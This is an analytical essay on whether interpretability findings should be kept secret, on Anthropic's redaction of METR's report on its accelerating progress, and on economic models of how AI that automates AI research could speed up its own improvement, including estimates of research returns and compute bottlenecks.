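If interpretability research helps make models more capable, publishing it for the sake of safety might bring dangerous systems closer. Soares (2023) argued in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that researchers should keep some findings private for this reason, though he accepted that secrecy would slow the field's growth. He supported interpretability research and guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capability.

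Soares worried that researchers would start finding serious capability improvements before they understood models well enough for interpretability to make a decisive difference to safety. He therefore thought they should start working in private before they found such improvements. He favoured a network across several organisations, whose members would share results freely with each other and promise not to use them to build more capable systems than anyone else had. He left it to researchers to weigh the downsides, and thought that openly published work aimed directly at capability was a much bigger problem.

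Hobbhahn and Chan also suspect that the better an interpretability tool is for safety, the more it helps capability. If so, there may have been no dramatic capability gains so far only because the tools aren't yet good enough to help much with either. They recommend showing risky findings to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. This requires someone to recognise which findings are risky, and one commenter on their post doubted that researchers could do so until years after publication.

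Researchers could also choose safer topics. A commenter on the H3 case suggested concentrating on models' values, because exploratory research into how transformers work will mostly help capability, where easy gains are more common. Knowing a model's goals could help a developer correct the model, whereas knowing how it plans could help improve its planning. It might also be safer to produce explanations for people than tools that let an AI interpret itself, though this distinction is hard to maintain with language models, which can read any explanation written in plain English.

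Nanda thinks the choice of topic matters more than the decision to publish. He wants a large, open field that includes academics who are enthusiastic about improving capabilities, and he considers a strict do-no-harm rule unrealistic. He would ask whether a result directly helps someone build more capable models without helping anyone understand them.

Some people go further and hope that faster progress through understanding would also be safer. Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher at Anthropic, reportedly thinks that understanding could lead to safer designs. A commenter on Soares's post argued similarly that any capability gains from interpretability should themselves be interpretable. This seems too optimistic as a general rule. People can build a system they don't understand out of parts they do, as a commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post objected. For example, every operation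 in a transformer is simple and well documented, but a trained transformer is still largely opaque.

Secrecy would also make the tools worse. Another commenter on Soares's post compared interpretability tools to machine learning libraries, which improved because thousands of people used them, complained and fixed small faults. He would accept capability arriving six months sooner, a figure meant only as an illustration, if it meant everybody could look inside their models fairly easily. The comparison makes sense if interpretability improves through many small repairs, but a closed group would lose less if it advances through a few large insights.

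Sceptics think interpretability gets too much credit in this debate. Casper suspects that much of the research may not matter much to engineers working on either safety or capability. Potts is more positive about its value for capability, but in August 2025 he still couldn't point to a clear case where interpretability had made AI safer. If interpretability has little effect on capability, keeping it secret brings few benefits and makes an already difficult field harder to work in.

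On this evidence, open publication looks like the better default, because the known capability gains are small or disputed, while secrecy immediately harms the research. But if a method clearly cut the cost of training a leading model, Soares's network would be worth its drawbacks.

### Anthropic's case for secrecy

A company that discovers such a method also has commercial reasons to keep it secret. Both motives were present in November 2026, when METR, after examining Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks, published its finding that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

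Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, gave two reasons for the redactions. The details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive, and publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which he said would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but thought the company had made the right decision.

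The safety argument deserves some weight, because if several rivals copied what had worked at Anthropic, more companies would be moving at the faster pace, and nobody could take the information back. But members of the network Soares proposed would promise not to use their findings to advance capabilities, whereas Anthropic continues to build more capable models with the methods it is protecting. Its secrecy may slow other companies without slowing Anthropic, and it also protected the company's lead while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Outsiders who haven't seen the evidence can't tell how much of it was dangerous rather than just commercially valuable.

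METR was free to publish its overall conclusions. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, it could also disclose what kinds of data it had seen, whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. This is much better than a report with undisclosed gaps. Still, METR said the public had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal. The redacted material included its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outside criticism would have been especially useful there, because METR's view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

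Anthropic's own account isn't an adequate substitute. METR also reviewed the company's public August risk report and judged that, overall, it understated the acceleration. McCandlish promised a further report with the company's analysis, but readers will have the same difficulty checking it if the evidence remains secret.

More people could examine the evidence without Anthropic publishing it. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, and thinks members should want to see the full METR report. A second group of independent researchers could also review it under the same confidentiality rules. Rivals would get no roadmap unless someone leaked the report. The public would still have to trust the reviewers, but someone outside METR and Anthropic could find a mistake.

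## How AI that improves AI research can feed back on itself

A speedup like Anthropic's keeps growing only if the extra research that better AI can do outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding further improvements.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give a toy example of this feedback. One AI researcher runs on a fixed set of chips and writes one paper a month. After two papers, it has learned how to halve the compute each copy needs, so the same chips can run two copies. Suppose the next doubling of efficiency takes three papers. Two copies can write them in a month and a half, compared with two months for the first doubling. If each doubling keeps taking 50% more papers than the one before, it takes three quarters as long, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

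If the second doubling instead takes six papers, the two copies need three months to write them. If the number of papers keeps tripling, the third doubling takes four and a half months. In both versions, AI does all the research and ideas get harder to find. Because the workforce doubles each time, progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

### The growth equation

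The usual mathematical version comes from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, as Ord explains. For AI software, it looks like this:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the software's efficiency, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) reflects how much a team loses by working in parallel. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because people duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β (beta) reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a team of constant size would improve the software by the same percentage every year. If it is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency cuts that percentage by about a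 quarter.

If β is above 0, a constant number of human researchers would therefore make slower and slower progress in percentage terms. Jones argued that technology kept growing over the long run because a growing population supplied more researchers.

AI can supply more researchers without population growth. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour depends on the number of chips (C) and on how efficiently the software uses them:

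L = C · A

Putting this into the growth equation gives:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

To get the percentage growth rate, divide both sides by A. The result is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, so progress accelerates even though nobody adds a chip. If β is larger, progress slows down. Researchers usually combine the two exponents into a single number, the returns to software research:

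r = λ/β

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, slows if r is below 1, and continues at a steady percentage rate if r is exactly 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, which is above 1 in exactly the same cases.)

### Two worked cases

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so r is 1.5. When efficiency doubles, the same chips supply twice as much labour, which by itself would make progress about 1.52 times as fast. But new ideas also get harder to find, which multiplies the pace by about 0.76. Together, the two effects make progress about 1.15 times as fast as before, so the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long.

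Swapping the values gives an r of about 0.67. Doubling the labour then makes progress only 1.32 times as fast, while harder ideas multiply the pace by 0.66. Together, these effects slow progress to 0.87 times its previous pace, so the next doubling takes about 1.15 times as long. The table shows both cases, assuming the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling of efficiency | Time taken if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 | Time taken if λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6 |
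| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 2nd | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| 3rd | 9.1 months | 15.8 months |
| 4th | 7.9 months | 18.2 months |
| 5th | 6.9 months | 20.9 months |
| 10th | 3.4 months | 41.8 months |

In the accelerating case, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so the total time is finite even if the doublings never end, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 2. Infinitely many doublings would take about 7.7 times as long as the first, or 7.7 years here, at which point efficiency would be infinite. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. He treats such a date as a sign that some factor missing from the equation must become dominant before then. The equation could still describe events well for a while, just as exponential growth can describe the early growth of a population that later runs out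 of food.

These exponents are illustrative, and small changes to them have large effects. The first ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take just under six years in the accelerating case and just over twenty in the slowing case.

How sharply progress speeds up also depends on λ. If a team lost nothing by working in parallel (λ = 1) and r were still 1.5, each doubling would take 0.79 times as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings would take a total of 4.8 times as long as the first, instead of 7.7 times.

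If r is below 1, the loop slows down instead of running away, but software can still improve very quickly for a year. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes only a month, because a huge AI workforce has just replaced the human one. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times better in a bit under a year. They think this is perhaps similar to the current yearly gain from software and hardware together. People might therefore have little time to adapt to the first few generations of AI that can do research by itself.

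### How researchers estimate r

The parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Researchers can estimate it before AI takes over research because humans have been supplying that effort for years.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which works as long as efficiency grows at a fairly steady rate. In their rough calculation both triple every year, so r is 1, exactly on the threshold. But the growth rate of efficiency is very uncertain. If research effort triples each year and efficiency grows 10x, the guess in the Epoch AI essay, r is about 2.1. With the 1.9x implied by Patel and Han's experiments, r is about 0.6. Disagreement about past progress is enough to put r on either side of the threshold.

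Eth and Davidson rely most on an Epoch AI study of image recognition, which compared improvements in training efficiency with the number of researchers in the field. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The true uncertainty is wider because counting researchers doesn't account for changes in their skill. Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a way of allocating limited resources), 1.6 for the amount of data that AI needs to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

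Eth and Davidson's best guess was that r for AI software is currently about 1 to 4. They reduced this to about 0.5 to 2 for a future in which the stock of chips stops growing, mainly because researchers would have less compute for experiments.

Forethought, the research organisation that published Eth and Davidson's paper, also published a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which explains each adjustment to the image-recognition figure. The follow-up defines r slightly differently, as λα/β, where α (alpha) is the importance of labour relative to compute for experiments.

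| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of r |
| --- | --- |
| Starting point: training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger sets of chips for which to invent new methods | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI can automate all the research | 1.2 |

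Only the starting figure is a direct measurement of research returns. The upward adjustments multiply it by almost 3 and the downward ones then divide the result by more than 3, so the final figure is close to the first. Each adjustment is reasonable, but several are little more than guesses.

Forethought uses a range from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of 1.2, to reflect the uncertainty. It concludes that progress would probably (about 60%) speed up after full automation, at least at first. That percentage follows from the chosen range, and would be 50% if the median were 1 instead of 1.2. The evidence supports the possibility of acceleration, but doesn't show that acceleration is more likely than not.

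### Forethought's simulations

Forethought used its estimate of r in a computer simulation of how fast progress might become and how long it might last. The simulation begins when a company replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which gives it 900 times as much labour. It assumes that the company's compute then stays constant and that nobody slows the work down to check safety or legal risks. The results depend most on the initial speedup, the returns to research, and the distance to the limits of software.

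The initial speedup is how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over AI research. Forethought uses a range of 2x to 32x, with a median of 8x. Even with 30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, the speedup would be far below 900x, because extra researchers get in each other's way and still have to share the same compute for experiments. In a simple economic calculation, the extra researchers alone make progress 2.8 times as fast and the faster thinking alone makes it 5.5 times as fast, for a combined speedup of about 15x.

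Forethought also drew on a survey in which five AI researchers estimated the effect on overall AI progress. Their answers ranged from 2x to 20x and averaged 5x, which Forethought converted to 10x for software alone. It chose a median below most of its estimates because weaker AI would already have found many of the easier improvements. The survey is weak evidence because it had only five respondents, who were guessing about a workforce that nobody has managed, but the calculation shows why a huge increase in labour might bring only a moderate increase in speed.

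Progress then speeds up if r, the returns to research, is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. With Forethought's median values, the acceleration is gentle at first, with each doubling taking about 97% as long as the one before. Forethought assumes that r declines steadily to 0 as software approaches its limits. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 a sixth of the way to those limits, and progress slows from then on.

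Forethought estimates that software could become 6 to 16 factors of ten more efficient before reaching those limits. It estimates that a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime, and assumes that training the first fully automated AI researcher would take about 10^28. Matching human learning would therefore reduce the computation needed by four factors of ten, or two to six given the uncertainty. Forethought adds another four to ten because human learning is far from ideal. For example, people see little data in a lifetime, and much of it has nothing to do with their work.

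This is the most speculative of the three parameters. The 700-fold saving for GPT-2 over seven years is less than three factors of ten, so even the low end of the range is far beyond anything recorded so far.

Forethought ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges. The results are in years of AI progress at recent rates, counting progress from both software and compute.

| Amount of progress | Chance that it happens within one year | Chance that it happens within four months |
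| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Forethought concludes that, averaged over a year, AI progress could easily be more than 3x faster and might be more than 10x faster, but wouldn't be 30x faster without a new paradigm. For comparison, about three years passed between GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, and ChatGPT. The takeoff Forethought describes is slower than Bostrom's fast takeoff, but it would begin with AI that already matched human researchers.

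The 3x result depends much less on the feedback loop than the 10x result does. Forethought assumes that half of recent progress came from software, so a year of software progress at the median initial speedup of 8x counts as four years of overall progress, which exceeds three years even if the pace never rises. To reach 10x, progress must usually keep accelerating for a long time, which requires high returns to research and distant limits. Forethought considers this combination plausible but unlikely.

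The upper bound of 30x comes from Forethought's assumption that each factor of ten counts as a year of progress. This leaves at most 16 years of progress in the simulation, so 30 years of progress could not happen in one year. A rate of 30x is still possible for a shorter period, such as ten years of progress in four months.

When Forethought changed its model to let AI speed up research gradually before full automation, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose from 17% to 32%, presumably because this version also used higher values for r and for the distance to the limits. Allowing for the time needed to train each new AI model made little difference. Forethought regards the simulations as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warns readers not to trust more than one significant figure. They are most useful for showing how the outcomes depend on the assumptions.

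### Automation, acceleration and explosion

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues define three separate terms. AI research is automatable when AI can, by itself, make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or chips. An "intelligence explosion" means that AI capabilities reach infinity in a finite time, which is stricter than most people's usage. In Forethought's simulation, AI does all the research, but progress may or may not accelerate, and nothing ever becomes infinite.

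Companies might not automate research even when they could, either because regulations require human researchers or because companies are slow to change how they work. Full automation also doesn't guarantee that progress will accelerate. In the worked case with an r of 0.67, AI does all the research and progress still slows down.

Acceleration doesn't require full automation. Cunningham and colleagues show this using elasticities, which measure the percentage by which an output rises when one of its inputs rises by 1%. In their basic model, a gain in efficiency affects the search for the next gain through two routes. It changes how hard new ideas are to find, and it makes AI more capable, which helps with research. They multiply the elasticities along each route, add the two products, and conclude that progress accelerates if the total is above 1.

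In the first worked case, the effect on new ideas is 1−β, or 0.6. The effect through AI is also 0.6, because a 1% gain in efficiency supplies 1% more labour, which speeds up research by 0.6%. The total is 1.2, so progress accelerates. It would still accelerate if a human team of constant size did some of the work, as long as the total stayed above 1.

This method also makes it easier to question the assumption that a 1% gain in efficiency supplies 1% more useful research labour. If it supplied only 0.5% more, perhaps because people still had to choose the projects, the route through AI would contribute only 0.3 and the total would be 0.9. Progress would then slow, even though ideas were no harder to find than before.

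Acceleration may also stop long before anything like an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training more than others, which could lead to a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose training has two stages that each use 50 units of compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to a hundredth. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Even if that stage needed no compute, the total would still be 50 until somebody improved the other one. Some improvements also have a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at best become twice as fast.

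Progress could even accelerate forever without reaching infinity in a finite time. Ord gives an example in which each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the workforce grows, because researchers learn from one another. If each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers, the growth equation becomes:

dA/dt = k · A · log A

The percentage growth rate now rises without limit, but A is still finite on every date. Ord thinks that a strong loop normally produces this kind of growth, faster than exponential but never infinite, in models that include the time each round takes.

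The number of chips needn't stay constant. If more capable AI earns a company more money, the company can buy more chips and data, which make its AI more capable again. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic loops, combined with the software loop, can cross the threshold when the software loop alone is too weak. They expect the larger economic loops to be slower. In Forethought's simulation, growth in compute would similarly add to the progress from software.

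Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses a similar threshold as a reproduction number, like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. The formula is R = χa/σ, where a is how much a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and training and reaches the next system, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, the effect of a small gain grows from one round to the next. In the simple model above, with no losses along the way, R equals λ/β, the same as r. Burtsev's main addition is to separate speed from feedback. A company that doubles its budget may progress faster without any change in R, and a company with an R above 1 may at first improve no faster than its rivals, so a steep capability curve isn't enough to show that AI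 is driving its own improvement. Several companies can also cross the threshold jointly when none would alone. In an invented example, two companies each have an R of 0.8 by themselves and gain another 0.3 from the other's discoveries, which makes their combined R 1.1. In Burtsev's model, R eventually falls below 1 again as the remaining improvements get harder to find.

### More labour or greater intelligence?

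The main weakness of the standard model is that A measures efficiency, so the model predicts how much AI labour the chips can supply but doesn't explain how more labour would produce a more intelligent AI.

Ord still sees the model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also try to make their successors more intelligent, and the best strategy would presumably combine this with efficiency gains. His point is fair if efficiency gains alone can make the loop accelerate, but the evidence that they can is weaker than Forethought's main estimate suggests.

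In an appendix, Forethought estimates r for gains in running efficiency only. It lowers the same starting figure of 1.4 to about 1, because a method that makes training four times as efficient may make the resulting model only twice as efficient to run. It then raises the estimate to between 1 and 2 to include distillation and other ways of making a trained model run more efficiently. But it doesn't apply the reductions for constant chips and worsening returns that took its main estimate from 4 down to 1.2. Reducing 1–2 in the same proportion gives 0.3–0.6, well below the threshold. Those reductions may be too large here, since making a trained model more efficient to run usually takes smaller experiments than training a better one. Even so, the case for acceleration seems to depend heavily on counting gains in capability as well.

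Forethought counts doublings of software by converting capability into labour. Software has doubled when a more capable model speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would. Forethought estimates that doubling the effective compute used to train a model is equivalent to about two doublings in the number of copies, which is between the 1.7 suggested by small machine learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. On this estimate, one copy of the better model speeds up research as much as about four copies of the old one.

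This exchange rate makes sense for work that many researchers can share, such as testing a thousand small changes to a training program. It makes less sense for a problem that a more intelligent model might solve but no number of copies of the old model could. The conversion could therefore make the loop look too weak as well as too strong. Forethought calls its conversion assumptions speculative.

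Modeling intelligence itself would require a way to measure it, and there is no agreed unit. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose strength has risen roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so the programs' odds of beating an opponent of constant strength have risen exponentially. Both descriptions are accurate, and whether AI progress appears to accelerate can similarly depend on the scale.

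A measure can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI's reliability on some task rises to 100%, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but its percentage score has only reached the maximum. Ord applies the same caution to efficiency, arguing that AI with unlimited effective compute would solve many problems but might still do badly at work where nobody can write down a clear test of success.

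Cunningham and colleagues make a related distinction between narrow capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, and broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The loop requires only the narrow kind, so AI could improve faster and faster at optimising AI software while improving slowly at most other jobs. They consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in broad capabilities, though it could lead to one. A narrow system might, for instance, discover a method that lets AI learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

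Ryan Greenblatt has tried to estimate how much of the gain would go to intelligence. According to Forethought, he thinks a million-fold increase in effective compute might provide 1,000 times as many copies that think four times as fast and are significantly more capable. In Forethought's illustration, 30,000 AI researchers that match top human experts become 30 million that surpass those experts by about three times the gap between a top expert and a median one. If this is roughly right, the result would be much closer to Good's idea than the equation alone implies. But his estimate is an informed guess about how developers would divide the gains, and nothing in the growth equation supports it.

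Cunningham and colleagues think it may be possible to measure the strength of the feedback loop without defining intelligence. They would need to know how much total research effort rises when a model's score on a general capability scale rises by a given amount. As of September 2026 there was almost no evidence on this, because studies of AI's effect on productivity didn't report how much more capable the models had become. They think the best evidence would come from a randomised trial. A company might, for example, give some researchers a more capable model than others and compare how much they got done.

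## What could slow the feedback loop

In the growth equation, research labour is the only input that changes. But AI researchers also need chips for their experiments, and in a software intelligence explosion the number of chips stays the same while the number of researchers multiplies. If a company had a million AI researchers but only last year's data centre, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments.

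### Experiments need chips

AI research is largely trial and error, and nobody can be sure that a method works until they have trained a model with it. Better researchers would waste fewer experiments, but once experiments were designed as well as possible, adding researchers would help little. If ideas also get harder to find, each discovery would take more experiments than the last, so progress with a fixed number of chips would slow.

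Economists use a formula called the CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") to describe how well one input can stand in for another:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function to AI research. The pace of software progress (Y) depends on compute for experiments (K) and research labour (L), with α as the weight on compute and ρ controlling how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is below 0, each input is of limited use without the other, so with fixed compute, progress has a maximum speed however many researchers a company adds.

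That maximum is the limit of Y as L grows indefinitely, with K fixed at 1 and both inputs weighted equally (α = 0.5). When ρ is negative, L^ρ approaches zero, so Y approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). Speeds in the table are multiples of the pace when K and L are both 1.

| ρ | Speed with 1,000 times as much labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 2x | 2x |
| −0.5 | 3.8x | 4x |
| −0.4 | 4.9x | 5.7x |
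| −0.2 | 10x | 32x |
| −0.1 | 18x | 1,024x |
| 0 | 32x | no limit |

Estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Researchers at Epoch AI, who pressed this objection, cited a study of American manufacturing that implies a value of about −0.4. If ρ is the same for AI research, even unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress less than sixfold.

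Forethought thinks ρ for AI research probably lies between −0.2 and 0. The economic studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands. Studies over longer periods also find values closer to 0. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms eventually redesign production to suit whichever inputs they have plenty of. Redesigning a factory may take years, but AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

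The manufacturing studies also measure the effect of adding more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times.

Forethought argues that experiments are the scarce input to AI research, and that chips are only a means of running them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Research labour and experiments then both grow during an intelligence explosion, so sceptics can't treat either as fixed.

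A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, meaning trials close in size to the largest training runs. Forethought replies that the number of these the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress doesn't seem to have slowed.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, doubts that this history shows small experiments are enough. A "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which are powerful AI chips. That is far more compute than such experiments used a few years ago. Companies may therefore have coped with fewer near-frontier trials because their medium-sized trials kept growing, which couldn't happen with a fixed stock of chips. Josephson's example of what small trials can miss is multi-query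 attention, a way to save memory. It looked unimpressive in 2019 because its inventors tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, but it later became important in large ones.

Forethought also finds the low speed limits implausible in their own right. With abundant labour, a company could optimise every part of its software, run smaller trials and stop unpromising ones early. Only one of several routes to better AI would need to avoid the compute bottleneck. Forethought's view of how much these measures would achieve is an intuition, though one informed by conversations with AI researchers, and it concedes that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed.

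Its very tentative conclusion is a 10–40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. By its analysis, the bottleneck would matter little in the early stages if ρ is between −0.2 and 0. The table qualifies this slightly, since 1,000 times as much labour speeds up progress 10x at ρ = −0.2 and 32x at ρ = 0, though either would be an extraordinary acceleration.

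### Opposite answers from the same four companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate ρ from AI companies instead of borrowing a value from factories. It uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The paper reports the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which is unrelated to Burtsev's σ. There is a speed limit if this elasticity is below 1, but not if it is above 1, because labour can then readily replace compute.

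If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is above 1, the loop accelerates when λ is larger than β, as in the simple growth equation. If it is below 1, the loop accelerates indefinitely only if β is negative, meaning that ideas would get easier to find as software improves. A constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

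The method relies on how companies respond to prices. If compute becomes much cheaper relative to wages, a company that can use it in place of researchers will buy a lot more of it per employee, while one whose researchers each need a set amount will keep roughly the same proportions and keep the savings. The elasticity is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

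With raw compute as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) was 2.58, suggesting that labour and compute were easy to substitute for each other. Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra near-frontier experiments.

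The estimates diverge because the price of compute fell, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose because training runs grew so quickly. Over the same years, wages made up a shrinking share of research spending. A company that spends a growing share of its budget on something is probably using it to replace something else if it is getting cheaper, but probably can't do without it if it is getting more expensive.

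Both results held when Whitfill and Wu left out 2024 or used only DeepMind, which has the best wage data. Another check was less reassuring than they suggest, because calculating compute prices differently lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, across the threshold. The limit this implies is remote, at more than 300x with equal weights, but whether a limit exists shouldn't depend on how compute prices are calculated.

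A more basic problem with the data is that companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The fixed ratio keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although the second estimate is supposed to show how companies respond when such experiments become more expensive. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. They also point out that if raw compute were the right measure, taking training compute into account shouldn't have changed the answer so much, which is a modest reason to take the pessimistic version seriously.

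In the pessimistic version, better algorithms don't relieve the compute shortage, because they reduce the compute needed for an experiment and for the full-scale run it has to resemble by the same proportion. Forethought's argument that experiments will need less compute therefore works only if researchers can learn enough from experiments that shrink relative to the largest models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on this as mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research might improve the extrapolations, but nobody has shown how reliable they are at the largest scales.

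### Why the debate needs experiments

More statistics of this kind may not resolve the debate. Ho and Whitfill (2025), writing for Epoch AI, argue that it rests on poor data and on a growth model that people apply far outside the conditions it was designed for.

Their own central estimates of r, the returns to software research, run from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI. Chan and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that an explosion is possible. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

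Ho and Whitfill got those figures by using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. A count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in transformers, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. Academic research is also left out if researchers count only one company's staff and compute. Effort has probably grown more slowly in universities than in companies, so a complete count might raise the estimate of r. To measure output, researchers have only an average rate of improvement and must assume it was constant.

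Correcting for compute, by contrast, lowers r substantially. Ho and Whitfill estimate that from 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7x a year, its staff about 2.3x, and the efficiency of language models about 3x. They attribute two thirds of the company's research input to compute, which gives an r of just under 1. But compute and labour were both growing in that period. If the stock of chips is fixed, only labour grows, and it accounts for the remaining third of research input. The r that matters for the feedback loop is then a third as large, or about 0.3. The same correction lowers the range of 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6.

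This calculation uses a ρ of 0, so it doesn't even include a maximum speed. Forethought's estimate of r also accounts for fixed compute, but only by lowering r from 4 to 3. Dividing r by three instead would reduce the final estimate from 1.2 to about 0.5, and acceleration would look unlikely.

The threefold cut also has weaknesses. Ho and Whitfill infer the importance of compute from OpenAI's spending. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, before adjustments that raise compute's share. Spending shares measure each input's contribution only if markets are competitive, and the markets for AI chips and star researchers may not be. The cut would also be too large if better algorithms reduced the compute that experiments need, as Forethought expects.

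Ho and Whitfill would rather run experiments than keep refining these estimates. A company or funder could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group improved the software. Researchers could also test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in larger ones, and separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms, as Patel and Han later tried to do. Testing a method at the scale of the largest models matters most, but it is also the hardest to arrange because it takes as much compute as training one of those models, and few organisations have that much.

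AI companies already have some of the missing evidence. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring developers to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments, and AI systems that do research. Those figures would replace the crudest assumptions in the studies by Whitfill and Wu and by Ho and Whitfill.

### How long each round takes

Ho and Whitfill also object that the growth equation sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel. With enough researchers, it predicts practically unlimited progress in five minutes. But experiments take time to run, and some can't start until others have produced results.

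Ord models this delay as the generation time, which is the time between one AI system and the successor it helped build. His main result is that capability can't reach infinity in finite time (a vertical asymptote) unless the generation time approaches zero.

It helps to start with the equations that leave out the delay. If capability A grows at a rate f(A), each small gain dA takes dA/f(A) units of time, and adding these up gives the time needed to reach infinity:

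t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting value of A to infinity

When dA/dt = A², each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the total time for all the doublings is finite and the curve has a vertical asymptote. The total time is infinite when dA/dt = A·log A, as in Ord's example of researchers who learn from one another. The logarithm of A then grows exponentially, so squaring A always takes the same time. If A goes from 10 to 100 in one year, it goes from 100 to 10,000 in the next and from 10,000 to 100 million in the third.

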